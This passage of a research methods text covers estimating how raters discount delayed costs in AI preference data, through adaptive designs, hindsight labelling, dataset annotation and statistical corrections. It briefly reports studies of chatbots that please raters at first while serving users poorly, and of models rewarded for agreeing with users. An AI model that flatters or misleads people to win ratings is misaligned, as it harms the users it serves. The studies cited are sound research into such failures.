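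They tested it on 20 hypothetical choices between a sum today and £100 later, with simulated people who discounted hyperbolically. *Step-DAD* (Hedman, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) added a pause after the tenth question to fit a model to the answers so far and briefly retrain the network for the remaining questions. The table gives lower bounds on the total information gained. Each extra 0.69 nats roughly halves the range of plausible parameter values.

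| Way of choosing 20 questions | Information gained (nats) |
|---|---|
| Fixed list written by a psychologist | 1.86 |
| Fixed list chosen by computer | 2.52 |
| Earlier adaptive method that plans one question ahead | 4.45 |
| Deep adaptive design, as Foster and colleagues trained it | 5.02 |
| Deep adaptive design, as Hedman and colleagues trained it | 4.78 |
| The same with retraining after question 10 | 6.71 |

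Adaptive questions were clearly better in these simulations, but every simulated person followed the model the designers had assumed. Hedman and colleagues tested wrong starting assumptions only on a different problem, locating a hidden signal source. As the assumptions got worse, the information gained by the original network fell almost to zero, while the retrained version still gained some. *TESTBED* (Kerrigan, Hedman and colleagues, 2026) compared several newer methods on eight tasks. No method was best on all of them, and a well-tuned fixed design did surprisingly well on several. Researchers should therefore simulate their own study before building an adaptive version.

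Choosing questions about long AI outputs differs from choosing questions about money. A computer can generate any sum of money, but somebody has to write and test each patch. Foster and colleagues' training method also assumes that designs can vary continuously. Dates can vary this way, but repairs come from a fixed pool. Hedman and colleagues note that methods based on reinforcement learning are better suited to such discrete choices. The speed of choosing questions matters less for patches, because each one takes several minutes to read. Labellers would barely notice the 25 seconds that the earlier adaptive method took to choose 20 money questions.

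Each patch also has its own unknown quality. An algorithm that selects pairs to maximise information about all the parameters may use its questions to estimate which patch is tidier, so researchers should have it maximise information about the discount rate specifically. The algorithm also won't select repair-free pairs or broken patches unless its model includes the problems those items are meant to detect.

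Adaptive money questions work partly by finding sums between which a person is indifferent. Patches A and B have no point of indifference, because only patch A needs a repair. Researchers can create one by giving patch B a repair due today. In the example, raters would be indifferent between a repair that takes two hours and 40 minutes today and one that takes four hours in 90 days. An even split here is informative because raters mind both repairs equally.

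A sensible compromise is to use the fixed table for most comparisons and choose the rest adaptively. The fixed comparisons provide controls and simple shares that anyone can check.

### Letting raters see the outcome first

Another option is to show raters the outcome before they choose. Liang and colleagues did this in the shopping experiments described earlier, and with simulated restaurant recommendations and course advice. For each task, they collected 11,000 preference labels from a language model, which compared conversations with two chatbots. With partial hindsight, they told the model whether the product it had bought met the shopper's requirement. In some experiments they gave it oracle hindsight, meaning all the outcome information.

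They then had 200 people in the United States use either the shopping chatbot trained on immediate feedback or the one trained on partial hindsight. Each participant had a requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television. Participants asked the chatbot about three products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

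| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People couldn't tell the chatbots apart by their first impressions, but one served them much better. Differences this large in later rating and utility would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 4 × 10⁻⁸ for both).

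A separate check measured how well the language model stood in for human evaluators. In each of ten scenarios, the majority of 30 people preferred the same shop as the model. But ten scenarios is a small sample, and a model that agreed with the majority only three quarters of the time would still match it in all ten about 6% of the time.

The simulated outcomes didn't have to be very accurate. One chatbot's true utility was −0.71 after training on immediate feedback, 0.18 when a large model simulated the outcomes, and 0.12 when a much smaller one did. Liang and colleagues argue that simulation errors do limited harm because they don't depend on the chatbot's answers, so the chatbot gains nothing by misleading the evaluator about the future. Partial hindsight still gave the evaluator no information about products it hadn't bought. One chatbot, for example, recommended a $950 dishwasher without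 mentioning a $770 one that also met the requirement.

Their theorem concerns an evaluator who sees N steps of the outcome. Let ΔR be the difference in total discounted reward between two complete outcomes, γ the discount factor per step, and b the sharpness of the evaluator's choices. If the reward at each step lies between r_min and r_max, the probability of preferring the first outcome lies within

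$$\Lambda\!\left(b\left[\Delta R \pm \frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}\right]\right) .$$

The second term is the most the unseen future could change the comparison, and it shrinks towards zero as N grows. With enough hindsight, the evaluator chooses almost as if she had seen everything. The proof assumes that γ is below 1, that rewards are bounded, and that she follows the logistic choice rule. It also takes the outcomes she sees as given, so the bound doesn't limit the harm from a simulation that gets them wrong.

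The guarantee can be weak over realistic periods. If rewards arrive daily and people discount at 0.0045 a day, the unseen part could be worth up to 148 times the daily range of rewards after 90 days of hindsight, and up to 43 times after a year.

For the two patches, a hindsight arm would show raters a record from day 90 in which the user has just spent four hours moving the program. Comparing this arm with the disclosure arm is useful because raters in both know about the work, but it is still in the future for those in the disclosure arm. If 31.0% choose patch A in the disclosure arm and 23.1% do in the hindsight arm, discounting is a plausible explanation. If both shares are 31.0%, the work seems to matter no more to raters once the wait is over, which would count against discounting. Comparing the hindsight arm with raters who saw only the release notes is less informative, because a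 difference could also arise if those raters overlooked the work or forecast it poorly.

Even the better comparison doesn't directly measure the rate. The repair is now in the past, and people may weigh work already done differently from work due today. Today's bug fix is in the past too, so its benefit may have lost some of its appeal. A detailed record can also make the repair more vivid than a one-sentence notice. The theorem takes γ as given, so it offers no way to estimate γ.

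### What to register in advance

Researchers can fit a discount rate in many reasonable ways, and some will give more striking results than others. Before collecting the main labels, they should publish a plan that fixes the following.

1. **The target.** This names the raters, the perspective they take, the person who does the repair and the range of delays.
2. **The main comparison.** For the table above, it could be the ratio of the two four-hour coefficients in the disclosure arm, adjusted for the repair-free share.
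3. **The model.** The plan gives the equation, the priors, the discount functions to compare and the rule for choosing between them. It also says how the analysis treats ties and differences between raters.
4. **Exclusions.** Researchers might remove raters who choose a visibly broken patch, but not those who seem inconsistent about later repairs.
5. **Failed checks.** If raters don't believe the stated probability, for example, the researchers will report only an implied rate.
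6. **The end of data collection.** The plan gives the number of raters, prompts and labels. An adaptive study also needs the algorithm, its starting assumptions and a stopping rule.

In an adaptive study, an algorithm gives different raters different questions, so a simple average of their choices mixes differences between people with differences between questions. Researchers should therefore also commit in their plan to analyse those labels with the full model and use raw shares only for the comparisons they assigned at random.

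## Annotating existing preference datasets for delay and visibility

People have already compared hundreds of thousands of pairs of AI outputs, and many of the resulting datasets are public. Annotating them for delayed drawbacks is cheaper than running a new labelling study. Researchers pick a dataset and keep the pairs in which one answer has a later drawback that the other avoids. They then code how large, late, likely and visible each drawback is, check the codes, and fit the model to the original labels. Nobody assigned the delays at random, so the estimate is weaker evidence than an experiment would give.

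### Explaining labels with coded features

Researchers already explain labels in this way using other features of an answer. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) investigated whether people reward chatbots for agreeing with them. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 random pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset, on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and code each feature as −1, 0 or 1. A logistic regression on these codes predicted 71.3% of human labels on new pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model (roughly 72%). A single feature changed the chance that an answer was preferred by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive.

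Estimating a discount rate requires finer codes than these, because a code of 1 could mean four extra hours of repair or forty. The regression also used a prior that pulls every coefficient towards zero, which helps prediction but distorts the ratios between them. If such a prior reduced the coefficients of 1.2 and 0.8 in the worked example by 0.1 each, the estimated rate would rise from 0.0045 to 0.0050.

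The closest precedent for coding delay is a paper on safety filtering, *SafetyAnalyst* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024). It used language models to list the harms and benefits of answering a prompt and to mark how likely and how extensive each one was, and whether it was immediate or downstream. A formula with 28 adjustable parameters, including a discount factor for downstream effects, then added up the harms and benefits. In a fit to 250 harmful and 250 benign prompts, immediate and highly likely effects dominated. But the labels recorded whether a prompt was harmful, not which of two answers somebody preferred. Two categories of delay are also too few to estimate a rate, and the fit kept every parameter between 0 and 1, so it could not have found that later effects count for more than immediate ones.

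Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, annotated the features of code completions, code edits and chat answers that programmers had chosen between. They fitted one regression to the programmers' choices and one to those of each of 13 AI judges. The best judges beat random guessing by only 6 to 18 percentage points. For code completions, judges gave clarity less weight than programmers did, perhaps because its value depends on longer-term matters such as a team's conventions. A language model may still be useful for annotating an output's costs, but its preferences are a poor substitute for programmers' labels.

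Other methods derive the features from the data. In *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024), a language model reads labelled pairs and proposes rules to explain the labels, such as choosing the more polite answer. The method groups similar rules, keeps one from each group, tests how well each predicts the labels, and discards the poor predictors. In one test, the researchers reversed the labels in AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs. A language model given rules learned from half the pairs agreed with 61% of the reversed labels in the other half, compared with 34% for a model without the rules. Findeis and colleagues stress that the rules lose information and that other rules could explain the same labels. A rule such as "avoid problems later" would suggest that raters care about later problems, but it wouldn't give the weight they put on a problem 90 days away.

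### Preferences that a dataset can measure

Some datasets can't reveal a discount rate, however many labels they contain. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes measurable preferences from expressed ones. A preference is measurable if the paired answers differ on the relevant feature, and expressed if that difference predicts which answer wins. If both answers always need the same repair, the labels can't be used to measure a dislike of repairs. Even if the repairs differ, when all are due within a week the labels can be used to measure the dislike but not how it changes with delays of up to a year.

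Their method finds measurable preferences without using the labels. It converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then describes the difference using 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A language model names each feature from examples, and another checks the name on 300 new pairs. The method uses the labels only in the last step, a regression that tests which features predict them, controlling for length.

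Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. In the five they examined most closely, the features predicted labels with an average AUC of 0.672 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.766 for a trained reward model. Where annotators had explained their choices in writing, 60% of the explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive ones. The researchers caution that the features may not cause the choices. They also removed coding and maths questions, because correctness may dominate those labels and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. An embedding could easily miss a single line of code that causes trouble in three months, so delayed problems probably need to be labelled directly.

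One of their results shows how easily another preference could be mistaken for discounting. In a dataset called Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 percentage points lower than answers that didn't. The examples suggested that this was because sustainability had nothing to do with the questions. Three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centre or left, which also makes indifference to the distant future a less likely explanation. A coder should therefore record how much worse off this user would be later for following the answer, not whether the answer mentions the future.

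Preferences also differed between the datasets. Refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points among Chatbot Arena visitors, while HH-RLHF annotators preferred answers that deflected unethical requests. Researchers should fit a separate discount rate to each dataset before considering a pooled one.

### Choosing a dataset

| Dataset | Material | Raters and labels | Main drawback for this purpose |
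|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | Conversations about values and everyday choices | Identifies annotators, many with plenty of labels | Little or no code |
| PRISM | Conversations about values and contested topics | Identifies people, with a median of six conversations each | Few costs that coders could date |
| HH-RLHF | General requests | Too little information to compare raters | Many answers have no later cost |
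| Chatbot Arena | Requests of every kind, including code | One vote per pair | Needs heavy screening |
| AlpacaEval | General requests | Four annotators for each of 648 pairs | Very small |
| Copilot Arena and EDIT-Bench | Code completions and edits | One user per pair | Mostly short pieces of code |
| Arena Webdev Preferences | 6,858 pairs of websites | One user per pair | Users judge the site more than its code |

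No dataset in the table combines realistic code with many labels per rater. Most have only one label per pair, so analysts can't separate disagreement from noise without collecting more labels. Mittal and colleagues collected extra labels on 30 pairs from each of their three sources. The majority agreed with the original user on 83% of completions, 67% of edits and 70% of chat answers, but the margins of error are wide because the samples are small.

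*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) introduced Arena Webdev Preferences, which contains only sites that built successfully and votes from people who had used them for one to ten minutes. The sites are therefore fairly comparable today, but voters would have trouble noticing untidy code behind a working page. The votes in *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) may have the same weakness. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) offers a better contrast, with 2,944 pairs of programs that solve the same problem but differ in commenting, complexity, modularity or readability. These differences affect later maintenance, but the programs have no due dates, so annotators would have to guess them.

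The table leaves out licences because terms can vary between releases of a dataset, and even between the prompts and answers in one release. Researchers should check that the licence for the copy they use allows them to send the text to a commercial language model and to publish the text with their codes.

### How much data survives screening

Screening can start with automatic tools. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) used Pylint, a program that flags poor coding practice, to find solutions that needed restructuring. It also built 3,145 pairs of code, each with one version that has a security flaw and one that is safe. The paper's preferences come from the tools rather than people, so they can't be used to estimate how people discount, but the same tools could find candidate pairs in a dataset with human labels.

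The table gives an illustration with invented percentages.

| Condition | Share kept | Comparisons left |
|---|---|---|
| Any vote | | 100,000 |
| The user wants code that somebody will keep using | 10% | 10,000 |
| Both answers work today | 50% | 5,000 |
| Later costs differ by at least an hour | 20% | 1,000 |
| Two coders agree on the size and delay | 70% | 700 |

If a quarter of the remaining labels involve repairs needed in about 90 days, researchers have 175 labels at that delay. By the earlier calculation, they need 535 labels per delay to detect discounting of a four-hour repair, so they would have to start with about 306,000 votes. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take 3.7 million votes. Real pairs would also vary in quality and repair size, so researchers would need even more votes than this.

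The last condition also introduces bias. Coders tend to disagree about drawbacks that are hard to notice, and raters probably overlook these too, so dropping the pairs coders disagree on makes raters seem more observant than they are. It is safer to keep these pairs and record the coders' uncertainty.

### A short codebook

Each coder sees the prompt and one answer, and codes every cost that would arise after the rating if the user followed the answer.

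| Item | Code | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Hours | Estimate the work on the day the cost falls due. Convert money at £20 an hour, and set aside harms with no sensible conversion. |
| Delay | Days, plus a band: 0 (within a day), 1 (2 to 30 days), 2 (31 to 180 days), 3 (181 days to two years), 4 (later or unknown) | Count from the rating. For payments in instalments, use the average date. |
| Probability | Low (10%), medium (50%), high (90%) or certain | Judge how likely the cost is if the user follows the answer. |
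| Visibility | 3: the screen states the cost. 2: a careful reader could work it out. 1: only an expert could. 0: nobody could from the screen alone. | Judge what the original rater's screen showed, not what the coder found elsewhere. |

Suppose a shop owner asks how to give her website a secure connection. One answer lists commands that install a security certificate valid for 90 days but doesn't mention that it expires. A competing answer adds a command that renews the certificate automatically. Suppose another user asks for the cheapest way to watch a football match tonight. One answer recommends a streaming service that is "free for 30 days" and then charges £12 a month, and another recommends a £10 pass for the night.

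| Item | Certificate without renewal | Free trial |
|---|---|---|
| Later cost | Visitors see security warnings until somebody finds the cause and renews the certificate | The user forgets to cancel and pays for five months |
| Size | 3 hours | £60, or 3 hours |
| Delay | 90 days, band 2 | 30 to 150 days, average 90, band 2 |
| Probability | High | Medium |
| Expected size | 2.7 hours | 1.5 hours |
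| Visibility | 1, because only someone who knows about certificates would expect it to expire | 2, because the wording suggests that charges follow |

The renewal command leaves the competing certificate answer with no later cost. The £10 pass has a certain cost of half an hour with no delay. With r for the coded probability and z for differences in immediate quality, length and style, the model is

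$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \gamma \cdot z - \kappa\,\big[r_A D(d_A)\,c_A - r_B D(d_B)\,c_B\big] .$$

With κ at 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.67 at 90 days, raters who notice the certificate problem would choose the answer that has it 37% of the time if the two answers were otherwise equal. The free trial answer would be chosen 46% of the time, because the £10 due tonight offsets half of the penalty for the later payments.

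Researchers can start by estimating a separate coefficient for each delay band, using only pairs with a visibility of 3, where raters are least likely to have overlooked the drawback. They can then add the other pairs and estimate a detection probability for each visibility level.

### Coding without seeing the label

A coder who knows which answer won will tend to find reasons for the result. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, show GPT-4o both answers and the winner, then ask which features probably led to the choice. This suits their aim of keeping a variety of preferences in later training, but it would make visibility codes circular.

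Suppose raters choose patch A 31% of the time, and whether the repair is visible doesn't affect their choices. A coder who sees the raters' choices calls the repair visible in 70% of the pairs where patch A lost and 50% of the pairs where it won. Patch A then wins 24% of the "visible" pairs and 43% of the "hidden" ones, so raters wrongly appear to overlook hidden repairs.

Coders should also not know which model wrote each answer. Researchers can estimate how many faults coders miss by adding answers with known faults, such as the certificate that expires. Two experts can code a random sample independently, which shows how much they disagree but not whether both are wrong.

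### Errors in delay and visibility

Random errors in coding delay flatten the fitted discount curve. Suppose half of the four-hour repairs are due now and half in 90 days, and a coder puts 20% of each group in the wrong band. Patch A's share rises from 23.1% to 24.7% in the group coded as immediate and falls from 31.0% to 29.4% in the group coded as 90 days. The estimated discount rate falls from 0.0045 to 0.0027.

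The effects of mistakes are harder to predict when the mistakes are related to something else about the answers. According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), large errors of this kind make estimates inconsistent, so even unlimited data would give the wrong answer, whereas small random errors mainly shrink the coefficients. For example, an annotator might assume that sloppy-looking code will break soon. If this makes the "immediate" patches less attractive by 0.2 in log-odds, the coefficients become 1.4 and 0.8, and the rate rises to 0.0062.

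Repeating the coding can help. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) builds on a method that measures the same thing more than once and uses one measurement as an instrument for another, which isolates the part they share. This works only if the errors are independent. If two language models both wrongly label sloppy code as likely to break soon, repeating the coding wouldn't remove that error.

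Coders can also miss the same problems as raters, which makes it look as if raters overlooked fewer than they did. Suppose half of the repairs are obvious, so that 95% of raters and every coder notice them. The other half are obscure, and only 33% of raters and 40% of coders notice them. Raters overlook 36% of all repairs, but only 23% of the repairs that coders record. The coders therefore need more time, expertise or information than the raters had. For code in public projects, the history of later changes may show which repairs somebody had to make.

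When a coder doesn't mention a repair, it shouldn't automatically count as zero hours. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* separately models whether a language model mentions a feature and which item it rates as having more of it. In this statistical model, the language model is more likely to mention larger differences, and it mentions some features more readily than others. A similar approach could treat an unmentioned repair as probably small or obscure.

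### Correcting the fit with a hand-checked subset

Researchers can let a language model code everything and have experts recode a random part. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* considers 5% to 10% of the texts typically enough. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) then uses the experts' codes to correct the machine's. For any average of interest, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \bar H_{\text{checked}} + \lambda\,\big(\bar M_{\text{rest}} - \bar M_{\text{checked}}\big) ,$$

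where H comes from the experts' codes, M comes from the machine's, and λ is 1 in the basic version. The machine's average bias cancels because it affects both M terms equally.

Suppose the machine codes 11,000 four-hour repairs with the 20% error rate above, and experts recode 1,000 of them. The table shows how many pairs per 1,000 have a repair with the stated delay and a rater who chose patch A. For simplicity, half of the pairs fall at each delay under both sets of codes.

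| Source of the codes | Due now, A chosen | Due in 90 days, A chosen | Implied rate per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, the other 10,000 pairs | 123.6 | 147.2 | 0.0027 |
| Machine, the 1,000 checked pairs | 134 | 145 | |
| Experts, the same 1,000 pairs | 126 | 153 | 0.0032 |
| Corrected | 115.6 | 155.2 | 0.0045 |

For the immediate repair, the correction gives 126 + 123.6 − 134 = 115.6. Dividing by the 500 immediate repairs per 1,000 gives a share of 23.1%, and the same steps give 31.0% at 90 days. The example recovers the true rate exactly because the checked pairs contain a typical mix of coding errors. In repeated samples, the corrected rate would have a 95% margin of about ±0.0031, compared with ±0.0033 for the experts' codes alone, so adding the 10,000 machine codes improves precision only about as much as adding 140 expert-coded pairs would.

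Choosing a better weight, λ, makes the machine values more useful. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) describes PPI++, a version that sets λ to the covariance between the human and machine values divided by the variance of the machine values, and limits it to between 0 and 1. For the log ratio here, λ is about 0.61 and the margin shrinks to 0.0027, about what 1,500 expert-coded pairs would give. More accurate machine coding would help more, since with a 5% error rate even the basic correction would match about 3,400 expert-coded pairs.

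Most applications of PPI use a machine to predict human judgements. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), for example, describes combining a few human ratings with many machine ratings. In a preference dataset, the human labels already exist and the errors are in the delay codes used to predict them, so the software must handle errors in predictors. According to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), the R package pspa handles errors in both predictors and outcomes, while ipd handles only errors in outcomes.

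**Design-based supervised learning** also combines machine annotations with a hand-checked subset, but it lets researchers check some kinds of pairs more often than others. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) requires a known, nonzero chance of selection for each item. Repairs due in a year may be rare, so experts might check half of them but only a tenth of the immediate ones. Each correction is then weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection, so it counts twice for a one-year repair and ten times for an immediate one.

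Small subsets can be useful. *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (2023) reports that with 25 expert annotations, this method's intervals contained the true value more than 86% of the time on all 17 text-classification tasks. That coverage is below the usual 95%, and the intervals were for how common a category was, which is easier to estimate than a ratio of coefficients.

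Adding machine codes can also make an estimate worse. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) notes that a model's accuracy often varies between kinds of case, and that including its poor predictions can cancel the benefit of its good ones. A language model might date an expiring certificate correctly but guess wildly at when a badly organised program will cause trouble. Keeping the model's probabilities, such as 60% for band 2 and 40% for band 3, helps because *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that the choice between full probabilities and a single best category can affect precision.

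All these corrections assume the experts' codes are correct. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses the case where those codes contain errors. If the experts miss obscure repairs, as the machine does, the basic correction aligns the machine with the experts but doesn't fix the mistake they share.

### Without randomised delay

Even perfectly accurate annotations would leave delay confounded with the type of problem. Certificates expire after 90 days, and badly organised programs become a burden after a year or more, so comparing the two delays also compares two types of problem. Controls for length and quality remove only the differences that annotators recorded.

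Limiting the analysis to costs stated on screen doesn't reproduce a disclosure arm either. Raters may vote for an answer because it is candid about its drawbacks, which would make the cost seem to matter less. If a rater assumed that the certificate would never expire, 90 days is still the right code for the delay, but we can't use it to infer how she weighed that delay.

The best retrospective evidence would come from pairs whose delays vary for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answers. For instance, streaming services offer free trials of different lengths, and the length may have little to do with how well an answer reads. Such pairs will be rare, so a more practical check is to add a sentence with a randomly chosen due date to a few hundred of the coded pairs and show them to new raters. If the old labels imply a discount rate of 0.009 a day and the randomised dates give 0.0045,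 about half of the apparent discounting came from something other than the stated delay, provided that the new raters resemble the old ones.
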